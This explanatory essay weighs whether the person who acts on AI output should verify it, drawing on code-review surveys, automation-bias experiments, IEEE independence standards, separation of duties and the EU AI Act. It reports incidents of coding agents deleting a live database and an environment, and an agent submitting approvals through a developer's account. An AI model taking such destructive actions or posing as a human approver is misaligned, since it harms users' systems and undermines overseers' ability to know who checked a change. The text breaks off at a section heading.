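# Should the person who acts on an AI output also be the one who verifies it?

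## The roles of producer, actor and verifier

AI systems write software patches, suggest diagnoses and answer questions, and some of what they produce is wrong. People act on these outputs when they merge the patch, treat the patient or follow the advice. The person about to act on an output may check it first, or someone else may. Software teams, hospitals and AI companies have made different choices about who checks.

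A developer on GitHub, a platform where companies store and review code, can ask Copilot to fix a bug. Copilot can act as a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. It writes the fix and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that goes through review before it joins the project. The developer then gets a request to review it, reads the changed lines, perhaps tries the program, and decides whether to merge.

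The case has three roles. The producer, here Copilot, makes the output. The actor uses the output, in this case by merging code into a product. The verifier judges whether the output is right before it takes effect. A developer who works alone is both actor and verifier, which is called self-verification (the term does not refer to an AI that checks its own work). If a colleague does the checking, the arrangement is called separate verification.

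GitHub supports both self-verification and separate verification. *Review output from Copilot* tells developers to check the agent's pull request thoroughly before merging it. If the owners of a repository (a project's code store) turn on the setting that requires approvals, the approval of the developer who asked for the patch does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

An output can also take effect before the merge. Many repositories run automatic workflows, which are scripts that build and test each change and can have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, these workflows do not run on Copilot's changes until somebody clicks a button to allow them. GitHub advises developers to inspect the changes before they click, so some of the checking comes before the first test result.

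The verifier can also be an AI system. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals required, an option that is off by default. Review by AI alone is already common. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same repositories and found that agents were the only reviewers for 57.63% of the agent-written pull requests that were reviewed.

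### Who holds the roles in four settings

In code review, the producer is increasingly an AI agent, the actor is whoever merges the change, and the verifier is whoever reads it before the merge. On a large team, one developer can prompt the agent, another can approve the change, and a third can merge it.

Clinical decision support software gives doctors and nurses recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. The clinician who treats the patient is the actor, and American regulation also gives that clinician the role of verifier. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the software lets the clinician "independently review the basis for the recommendations" and not rely primarily on them, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support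 (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

Two groups of people judge chatbot answers. Users ask questions, may act on the answers, and can often rate them with a thumbs up or down. Paid raters score or compare answers for the chatbot's developer, which uses the results to train or test its models.

AI debate is a research method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to the same question and a judge, either a person or another model, picks an answer. The debating systems are the producers and the judge is the verifier, but most experiments have no actor.

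A paid rater or debate judge often doesn't act on the output they check. For example, a rater who accepts a wrong answer about a drug dose doesn't then give the drug to anyone. Studies of raters and judges can therefore show how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, but they provide much less evidence about whether people check better or worse when they must also act on the output.

### Misses and false alarms

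A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. A false alarm is a correct output that the verifier rejects. (In hospitals the phrase usually means an alert that a machine raises without cause, but in this sense it is the checker's mistake.) Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a fairly careful verifier goes through them all:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
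|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 3 (misses) | 7 | 10 |
| Correct outputs | 81 | 9 (false alarms) | 90 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The verifier catches 70% of the errors. Before the check, 10% of the outputs were wrong. Of the 84 that pass, 3 are wrong, or about 3.6%. The verifier also rejects nine good outputs, which make up more than half of its rejections.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a verifier's worth, because approving everything scores well when errors are rare. The verifier in the table makes 88 correct judgements out of 100, but someone who approved everything unread would make 90, with ten misses and no false alarms. Comparing two arrangements therefore requires both error counts and some idea of how much harm each kind of error does. A missed dosing error can kill a patient, while a wrongly rejected patch may waste an hour of a developer's time.

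### Automation bias

People who check the work of machines are prone to automation bias. They tend to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to overlook what the system did not flag, an error of omission.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested how well people catch an automated aid's errors. Eighty students worked through simulated flights in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments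 contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six directives on average, and only one student followed none.

The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it. The aid helped when it was right, but its users did worst when it was wrong, which is the only time a verifier is useful. The students followed its wrong directives even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. The subjects were students and the aid was a simple alerting program, so the exact rates should not carry over to doctors or to current AI, but both kinds of error also occur elsewhere.

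Errors of omission are easy to overlook because there seems to be no output to check. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on nursing, gives the example of a novice on a hospital ward who puts off reporting a patient's slight decline because "the system did not flag anything". *MDEF-AI*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, has a separate term, "AI omission trust", for treating a missing alert or a low risk score as reassurance. If the system was supposed to raise an alert, the absence of one is an output like any other, and a clinician who wrongly relies on it has missed an error.

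*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, covers automation bias and the closely related problem of complacency, which arises when several tasks compete for an operator's attention. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system must enable the people who oversee it to stay aware of automation bias. The duties for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

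### Four senses of independence

One response to automation bias is to add a second, "independent" verifier. "Independent" can mean at least four things, and a verifier can be independent in one sense but not the others.

In the plainest sense, a separate verifier is a different person, but even this is hard to establish once agents work through people's accounts. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026 to the end of the study two weeks later, people's accounts made 263 merges into the main branch, and every one had an approval from an account other than the author's. Yet 71 of them (27%) rested only on an approval that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's account. The agent was sometimes relaying Manji's decision and sometimes making the assessment itself, and nobody recorded which. This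 is one small company, and Manji was describing his own workflow, but the case shows that two account names on a merge do not prove that two people looked at it.

A verifier can also be independent by having different information or by consulting other sources. A radiologist makes an independent check by reading a scan without seeing a colleague's verdict, since knowing the verdict would prime the reading. Both engineers Manji surveyed said that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff (the list of changed lines). Under the American rule on decision support, the clinician who will treat the patient is also expected to make this kind of independent check, by going back to the grounds for the recommendation.

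A colleague with the same deadline as the actor has the same incentive to approve a patch without checking it carefully, regardless of what that colleague knows. Sharing a job can itself weaken people's motivation to do it well, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

Last, two verifiers can have different sources of error. The verifier in the table missed three wrong outputs. A second verifier of equal skill, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would catch about two of them. A second verifier with exactly the same blind spots would catch none, even with more effort. People with the same training may share blind spots, and so may an AI reviewer and the agent that wrote the code if both are built on the same model.

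Software engineers have had formal definitions of independence for decades. The engineering association IEEE maintains a standard, number 1012, for verification (does the product meet its requirements?) and validation (does it serve its intended use?). IEEE (2025) published the current edition, 1012-2024, in August 2025. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) defined independent verification by three parameters:

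- Technical independence means that the verifiers took no part in developing the software and form their own understanding of the problem. They use their own test tools, or first test any tool they share with the developers, because a fault in a common tool can hide a fault in the software.
- Managerial independence puts the verifiers in a separate organisation. They choose what to examine, how and when, and they report to the programme's managers without needing the developers' permission.
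- Financial independence keeps their budget out of the developers' hands, so that nobody can stop an analysis by diverting the money.

Technical independence means that the verifier is a different person, with different information and different sources of error. Managerial and financial independence both concern incentives, which suggests how much trouble IEEE expected incentives to cause. The annex treats all three as matters of degree. In the "classical" form, a separate organisation has full independence of all three kinds, and regulations generally require this form where a failure could kill people. In the "internal" form, the developer's own staff do the checking, preferably people who did not work on the product. IEEE warned that such staff can miss an error because they share the assumptions that hid it from the developers, and that peer pressure can make their checks less effective.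 The annex still allows the internal form where the staff's knowledge of the system matters more than an outsider's objectivity.

NASA reserves outside verification for its most important projects. *SWE-141*, a requirement in the agency's software engineering rules, makes it mandatory for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others. NASA uses the same three kinds of independence because, it says, developers may have conflicts of interest or unintended biases about their own work. A 1993 National Academies report on Space Shuttle software called independence the "most misunderstood" characteristic of this kind of verification and warned that deadlines and tight budgets push managers to cut it back.

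These rules separate the verifier from the producer, and they do not transfer directly to AI. When a machine wrote the patch, any human reviewer is someone other than the producer, including the developer who will merge it. Whether the verifier should also be separate from the actor remains an open question. The engineers' reasoning applies to an actor who is attached to the output the way an author is. Developers may well be attached to a patch that they specified and are waiting for, but how attached is unclear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that even the count of independent reviews depends on whether the person who prompted the agent is considered the patch's author or its reviewer.

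### Three positions

Some argue that the actor should verify the output, because the actor knows what it is for and is accountable for the result. Others prefer a separate verifier, because someone who neither requested nor needs the output will judge it more impartially. A third view is that the choice should depend on the stakes, with actors verifying outputs themselves for minor, reversible actions and a second person checking when a missed error would do serious harm.

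## The case for checking by the person who acts

People who favour self-verification argue that the person who acts on an AI output must check it first and answer for the result, whatever anyone else does later. They don't always object to a further check.

### Who places the duty on the actor

Some open-source software projects have recently written this view into their rules. Outside contributors submit code changes to these projects, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept them. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub and found that 118 had a policy on AI-assisted contributions. Of these, 88 required human oversight, which generally meant that contributors had to review the code, understand it and be able to explain it.

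A larger study gave similar results. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular repositories. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI-assisted code, and 67% required a high level of human involvement. Only nine explicitly accepted a lower level. About 43% held the contributor accountable for the submission, and the rest did not mention accountability. The rules are very new. Of the 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 were created in 2026, and about half of the 92 have already been revised.

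The *AI Tool Use Policy* of LLVM, a large project that maintains tools for building compilers, is a typical example. Contributors must read and review everything the AI generated before asking another project member to look at it. They are "fully accountable" for it and should be able to answer questions during review. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand.

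These policies do not make the contributor the only verifier. A contributor acts on the AI's output by submitting it, and a maintainer acts on it again by merging it. The developers of uv, a tool for Python programmers, hold contributors responsible for the code they publish but add that "we are responsible for any code we merge and release". The policies are good evidence that maintainers want the people who act on AI output to check it, but not that maintainers think this check is enough.

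Professional rules work similarly. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without reading the cases. The signature made the second lawyer answerable for work done by a colleague and a chatbot. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding properly to its recommendations and should be able to give reasons for following them.

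### What the actor knows and stands to lose

One argument for having the person who acts on an output verify it is that they know what it is for. Suppose a developer asks an agent to round the prices on an invoice. The agent can round each line or only the total, and both versions run without errors, but only one matches what the company's accountants expect. The developer probably knows which. A reviewer who sees only the changed code may not realise there was a choice.

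Reviewers report this difficulty. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests (*Plausible Is Not Enough*, 2026). In the survey, 158 respondents said AI-authored changes were harder to approve than human-written ones. The most common reason, given by 41% of them, was missing project context, such as business rules or earlier technical decisions.

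The argument fails if the person who acts also lacks the context, and reviewers don't assume that the person who prompted an agent has it. To clarify difficult logic, 71% said they would ask the author of human-written code, but only 50% said they would ask the person who prompted AI-authored code. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the prompter is only a partial substitute for an author, because the prompter can take responsibility for the change but can't necessarily explain it.

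The actor may also have the most to lose. A developer who has to repair the product at night when it breaks has a good reason to read the patch carefully. This incentive is strongest when people act on their own behalf, such as when they use a chatbot's advice to fill in their own tax return. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A doctor's mistake injures the patient, and a casual contributor to an open-source project can leave after the merge. The actor also has an incentive to accept the output, because doing so finishes the task immediately, while the harm from an error is uncertain and may come much later.

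Answerability is meant to fill that gap. A named person who has to explain an error, and may face a penalty for it, has a reason to check even when the harm falls on others. Naming a single person also makes it easier to find out later whose check failed. An investigator would have had trouble doing that with the unrecorded approvals at Manji's startup. When two people share a decision, each can say that they relied on the other.

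Naming an owner is of little use, though, if that person can't explain the change. Survey respondents could choose the two items that would most help them review efficiently. They chose a named maintenance owner about equally often for human-written code (14%) and AI-authored code (13%). But they chose an explicit statement that the submitter could explain and maintain the change about twice as often for AI-authored code (34%) as for human-written code (16%).

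### What a handover costs

If the person who acts on an AI output doesn't check it, someone with less context has to. For example, a developer who specified a patch for an agent to write may know which cases are risky and which assumptions the agent made. A reviewer has to work these out from the code, the description and the tests, all of which the agent may have written.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, their other paper on the survey, asked what reviewers required of an AI-authored pull request before they would begin a detailed review:

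| Condition | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It passes the automatic tests | 66.5% |
| It has a clear description or intent | 56.9% |
| There is evidence that a known human will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| It includes an explicit statement of ownership | 32.2% |
| Same conditions as for any other pull request | 19.2% |

When the submitter has not done this work, many reviewers postpone or skip the pull request. About 65% were more likely to do so when it had a vague, generic AI-written description, and 51% when it changed the program's behaviour without adding tests. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not stay to see it through, 56% wanted the newcomer to show that they understood the change before the review.

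Reviewers who go ahead with a review take over the submitter's work. To check difficult logic, more respondents said they would run or inspect the tests if the code came from AI than if a human wrote it (65% against 52%), and more said they would rewrite part of it themselves (21% against 11%). Of 128 respondents who gave usable comments on unequal effort, 43% described debugging or validation work that submitters had shifted onto them. One objected to a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The researchers call this burden on reviewers "reviewability debt".

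These are stated judgements, and nobody observed the respondents at work. The survey ranked review activities by the time they took but didn't measure minutes, so it can't show that AI-authored changes take longer to review overall. It also can't show that a submitter's check catches errors a reviewer would miss. The respondents were reviewers, who have an interest in getting submitters to do more.

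A submitter can also reduce the extra work of a handover by passing on test results, listing the assumptions and marking which parts the AI wrote. The extra work has some value, since a reviewer who has to reason through the code from scratch relies less on what the submitter believed about it.

### Keeping up skill and care

Checking also teaches the person who acts. A developer who has traced how a patch works is better prepared to repair it six months later, and a doctor who works through the reasons for a diagnosis gets practice in diagnosing. The AI policy for Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to understand their changes well enough to explain, without AI tools, what the changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system.

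Rahman and colleagues call it "understanding and ownership debt" when a project merges code that no human can explain or take responsibility for. They offer this as an interpretation, since the survey didn't follow any code after the merge. Checking also teaches the actor very little if they only skim the patch and click "approve". Separate review spreads knowledge of the code to a second person, which self-verification can't do.

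Having somebody else check may also lead to social loafing. A contributor who expects a maintainer to find the bugs may submit a patch without reading all of it, and the maintainer may assume that the contributor has already tested it.

How much this matters depends on how far effort falls. Suppose the actor is the verifier from the earlier table, who caught 70% of the errors and missed three. An equally good reviewer would reduce those three to about one. If the actor then stops checking altogether, three errors get through again. For the pair to do worse than one careful actor, both would have to drop from catching 70% of errors to below about 45%, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Carelessness can therefore easily cancel the benefit of a second check, but it has to be severe before adding the check makes the result worse.

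### Whether accountability catches errors

Much of this case depends on the claim that people who must answer for an output will find more of its errors. Acting on an output is not enough to ensure that a person catches its errors. In Skitka's flight simulation, students did both the acting and the checking, yet 23% of those with an automated aid followed all six of its wrong directives.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students do a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. Some students were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for their response times, some for how well they tracked the target, and some for nothing. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias than those accountable for nothing. Accountability for response times or tracking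 did not reduce it.

This result supports the argument, but the students had several tasks competing for their attention, and accountability helped only when it covered the quality of their decisions. Much like the students who were accountable for speed, a developer whose manager counts merged patches or a doctor whose hospital counts patients seen per hour is accountable for something other than catching errors.

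Results with professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a related experiment with trained pilots using airline-type cockpit automation. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professional pilots already feel accountable and an experimenter's instructions add little. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation against other information more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and it may mean that careful pilots also feel more responsible.

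In a later experiment, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students whose aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability removed the difference. This fits the earlier finding with students, though this study was also small and used a short task.

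All three experiments varied how accountable people were, but none compared an actor with a separate verifier. A hospital or software company could hold a separate verifier accountable for accuracy in the same way. The experiments therefore support holding whoever checks accountable for the quality of the check. They favour self-verification only where the actor is easier to hold accountable than anyone else, which is often true of a doctor or lawyer and less often of an anonymous contributor.

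Accountability may also change which errors people make. If verifiers are blamed for misses but not for false alarms, their safest course is to reject anything doubtful. Reviewers in the survey were asked what they would do if part of a change was probably not wrong but they couldn't verify it in time. For human-written code, 19% said they would block approval until they had resolved the doubt, compared with 44% for AI-authored code. Blocking may well be right for security-sensitive code, but if the unverified part is probably not wrong, most of these changes would be fine.

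### Responsibility without time or competence

The main objection is that responsibility gives a person a motive to check, but not the time or skill to do it. A doctor with five minutes per patient gets no extra time when the hospital declares them responsible, and a beginner who can't read a piece of code can't find its bugs. Doctors are already responsible for their patients, yet in trials some still follow wrong AI advice. Tech Policy Press' commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns that a person can stay responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine, so that oversight becomes "procedural theater". Worse, an organisation that knows its staff can't check properly may still find it useful to have someone to blame.

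Defenders of self-verification can reply that people responsible for checking an output should have the means to check it, and that people without those means should not act on it. Some open-source projects already have rules like this. LLVM advises newcomers to keep their contributions within what they can understand, and the AI coding project Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time, which also limits how much they have to check. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system. CSET also warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so training alone would not be enough.

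People who act on an AI output may lack the time or competence to check it. A separate verifier needs both too, so this objection counts against self-verification only where someone else has more of them, which is sometimes the case. Some people who can't check an output can delay acting or not act at all. An open-source contributor, for example, can wait a week or submit nothing. But a doctor on a busy shift can't send the patients home, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can't get medical training before deciding whether to believe the answer.

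## The case for a separate verifier

By the time the actor checks an output, they have asked for it, waited for it and perhaps planned the next task around it. Supporters of separate verification argue that a person who did none of this will judge the output more fairly, and that requiring that person's agreement makes the output harder to abuse. They usually still want the actor to check the output, but not to have the only say.

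### What the actor brings to the check

A developer who rejects a patch still has to fix the bug, so they have more reason to accept it than a separate reviewer, who can reject it and return to other work. Someone in a hurry to act on an output may also skip the check entirely. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an Amazon engineer said people were relying on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

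The coder in Nolan's title is Alexey Grigorev, who was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the agent erased the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support team. He later wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and execute the changes. A colleague might have stopped the deletion, but Grigorev might have too, since Claude Code can be set to ask for permission first. The case therefore supports having a check, whether or not a separate person does it.

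The person who acts on an AI output may also have adopted the AI's view of the problem. A doctor who has read the software's suggestion that a shadow on a scan is probably pneumonia will find it hard to look at the scan afresh. A colleague who hasn't seen the suggestion doesn't have this difficulty. The doctor could also make an independent check by writing down a diagnosis before opening the software's, but once the doctor has seen the suggestion, only someone else can make that check.

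The person who acts on an output may also have steered it. Developers often ask an agent for a patch, point out faults and have it try again until they are satisfied. Any remaining errors are ones the developer didn't recognise, so the same developer is unlikely to find many by reading the patch again, but another person might find some. Steering can also begin with the first question. Someone who asks a chatbot why an expense is tax-deductible, instead of whether it is, has asked only for reasons to claim it.

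### Separation of duties

Accountants involve a second person for a different reason, which is to make fraud harder. They divide each transaction among several employees, which is called separation (or segregation) of duties. One employee authorises a payment, another has access to the money, a third records the payment, and a fourth compares the records with the bank statement. A clerk who did all four jobs could invent a supplier, approve its invoices, send the money to a private account and record it as printing costs. If the jobs were divided, the clerk would need an accomplice to do this.

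Segregation of duties is meant to prevent theft and reveal honest mistakes. AGA's *Internal Controls* (2026), a set of slides from an American association of government accountants, lists it among the controls that can reduce the risk of "fraud and mismanagement". GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, from the audit office of the US Congress, applies it to computer systems and gives it its own category next to access controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies a similar idea to outside auditors. It bars an accounting firm from keeping the books of a listed company that it audits, because the firm would then be auditing its own work.

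A second person can protect against fraud even if they are no better at finding errors, partly because a would-be thief knows that someone else will look. Self-verification offers no protection against fraud, however competent the verifier, because a dishonest person wants the output to pass. An insurance employee could word a friend's claim so that an AI system recommends paying it, then approve the recommendation. A developer could have an agent add a hidden login to a program, approve the code and, if anyone noticed, call it the agent's mistake.

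Separation of duties has known weaknesses. Two people can collude, a manager can pressure a subordinate to sign, and a small organisation may not have enough staff to divide the work. Separation also depends on restricting what each person can do. In finance, the person who approves a payment should be unable to send it. A software team can get a similar effect by requiring a second approval before a merge, although, as the approvals at Manji's startup show, one person may control both accounts.

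Software companies sometimes cite SOC 2 as their reason for requiring a second reviewer. A SOC 2 report is an auditor's assessment of how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, and business customers often ask to see one. The criteria come from *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), published by AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. Under the criterion on managing changes, which Cloudaware's *CC8.1* reproduces, a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" in line with its objectives.

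The criterion requires approval, but it doesn't set a number of reviewers or require the approver to be someone other than the author. Each company chooses its own controls, and the auditor examines whether they meet the criterion and whether staff follow them. Many companies require review by a colleague and must then show that it happens, which is one reason a startup preparing for a SOC 2 audit, such as Manji's, keeps records of approvals. The two-person rule is such a company's own policy, which it could replace with another control that satisfied the auditor.

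### Errors in one's own work

Experiments give some support to the common belief that it is hard to see errors in one's own work. Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading*, found that university students were worse at detecting errors in essays they had written than in essays by someone else. A common explanation is that writers know what a sentence is supposed to mean and read that meaning into it, even when a word is wrong or missing.

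People are also less critical of their own reasoning than of other people's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), participants solved logic problems and gave arguments for their answers. They then judged arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument.

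Some of them may have changed their minds on a second reading. But they were more likely to reject their own argument when their answer was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't just being hostile to a stranger. They were better at telling good reasoning from bad when they believed it was somebody else's.

### When an AI did the work

Neither experiment involved AI, and the results may not carry over to a person who only requested the work. A developer who asks for a patch is reading unfamiliar code when they open it. They have no memory of typing the right variable name that could make them overlook a wrong one. In this respect the developer is more like a colleague of the author than the author, and the proofreading result gives little reason to bring in anyone else.

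The second experiment could even support having the actor verify the output. If people judge reasoning more strictly when they think it came from someone else, then actors who regard a patch as the AI's work may check it more strictly than they would check their own. They may lose this advantage as they contribute more to the output. A developer who has spent an afternoon correcting an agent probably thinks of the result as partly theirs, while one who typed a single line probably doesn't. People also don't always check a machine's work strictly. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the automated aid's wrong directives, even though they hadn't written them.

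The request is the one part of the work that does belong to the actor. Suppose the developer in the earlier invoice example misunderstands what the accountants expect and asks for the wrong kind of rounding. The agent implements it correctly, and the patch looks right to the developer because it does what they asked. The developer won't find the error however carefully they read the code, but a colleague who has dealt with the accountants might see it at once.

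A separate verifier therefore has the clearest advantage with errors in the request, because the actor's own misunderstanding produced them. The advantage is less clear with errors the AI made in carrying out a sound request, because the actor did not make those errors and knows what the output is for. A direct test would be to give the same AI outputs to the people who requested them and to equally skilled colleagues, and count the errors of each kind that the two groups found.

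### Two people for a biometric match

European lawmakers have required a second person for one type of AI system, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The category excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as the face recognition that unlocks a phone.

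The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of Article 14(5) of the AI Act. Under this rule, providers must build in or specify oversight measures to ensure that the organisation using the system takes "no action or decision" based on an identification unless it "has been separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons". Both people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority".

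A broad exception covers systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so a country that uses the exception removes the second check where a person may need it most.

The rule applies from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new date after delays to the technical standards that providers need. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

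Article 14(5) requires a weaker form of separate verification than it first appears to. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, so the operator and a colleague from the same organisation are enough. Neither the article nor the recital specifies whether the colleague may know the operator's verdict before checking, so a check influenced by that verdict might still count as separate. Under the recital, it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically, to avoid unnecessary burden or delay. Such a log can't prove that both people looked at the faces before confirming a match.

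### The dispute over sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026, reports that Amazon had introduced a similar rule for programmers led to a public dispute. Earlier that month, an outage of nearly six hours had left customers unable to check out or see prices on its website and app. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had asked engineers to attend a meeting about this and other failures. A briefing note seen by the newspaper listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to the newspaper, Treadwell also wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

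Amazon denies that junior and mid-level engineers need such a sign-off, according to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026). In a public statement, the company said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

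Other reports suggest that Amazon was tightening its checks. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cited press accounts that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting, and that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, cited a Business Insider report on internal documents that described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. A two-review rule for every change to a critical system would be compatible with Amazon's denial, which concerned requirements for engineers who use AI.

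In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes, and it deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad access rights. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the division then made "peer review" mandatory for access to live systems without specifying who counted as a peer.

None of these reports gives outage figures from before and after a change in review, so they can't settle whether a second reviewer prevents outages. In the incident that Amazon acknowledges, a colleague would have caught the bad advice only if they knew that the wiki was out of date. A senior engineer is more likely to know this, but then the benefit comes as much from the reviewer's experience as from having a second person.

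### Less knowledge at a higher price

The actor normally knows more about the purpose of an output, but a separate verifier can know more about the subject. A radiologist, for instance, may never have met the patient but reads scans better than the family doctor who will treat the patient. The critics' objection that a separate verifier usually knows less about the task is therefore only partly true. They also object that a separate verifier adds to the cost.

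The actor can also tell a separate verifier much of what they know about the patch's purpose, but they can't gain the detachment of someone who never wanted the patch. In a careful handover, the actor would give the verifier the requirements but hold back the AI's explanation of why its solution meets them, at least until the verifier has formed a view. This takes time, and some knowledge will still get lost. David Loker, an executive at CodeRabbit, which sells code review tools, told Nolan about AI-generated code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's system. The code might have passed a quick review and would then have brought down the database.

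The objection that a second verifier takes too much time is harder to answer. To catch about two of the three errors left in the earlier table, an equally skilled second verifier would have to read all 84 outputs that had passed, and would also reject about eight correct ones. At ten minutes an output, that is 14 hours of work to catch about two errors. Hospitals accept this kind of extra work when they have two nurses check a dangerous drug, but few companies would do it to catch a misaligned button.

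The people best able to check AI output are often the busiest. In a 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Requiring senior engineers to check every junior colleague's AI-assisted change would add to that load, and an overloaded verifier may approve changes as hastily as the actor would have.

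Supporters can answer that an organisation could use a second verifier only for payments above a certain sum, drugs with a narrow range of safe doses, or changes to critical systems.

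## The case for deciding by stakes and cost

Supporters of the third position would have a second person check an output only where this prevents more loss than it costs.

### When a second check pays

The loss that a second check prevents depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI's output is wrong.
- m is the first checker's miss rate, the share of wrong outputs they accept.
- q is the added detection, the share of those misses that a second checker catches.
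- L is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

A wrong output gets past the first checker with probability p × m. The second checker stops a share q of these errors, and each one stopped saves L. If c is the cost of the check, it pays when

p × m × q × L > c

Suppose a building firm uses an AI system to draft price quotes (all the figures are invented). The system gets 5% of the drafts wrong. The employee who sends them out misses 40% of the wrong ones, and each wrong quote that reaches a customer costs the firm £2,000. Two quotes in 100 therefore go out wrong, an average loss of £40 per quote. If a colleague also checks each quote, the firm saves £12 per quote if the colleague catches 30% of the missed errors, and £28 if the colleague catches 70%. If the colleague's time costs £60 an hour, the second check saves money overall if it takes less than 12 minutes per quote in the first case,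 or less than 28 in the second.

The colleague will also reject some good quotes. Let f be the share of correct outputs that only the second checker rejects, and W the cost of each such false alarm. The check then pays when

p × m × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

If either colleague wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct quotes, and each false alarm costs £50 to sort out, false alarms cost an average of £4.75 per quote. That leaves £7.25 per quote for the weaker colleague's time and £23.25 for the stronger one's.

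### Rarer errors and greater harm

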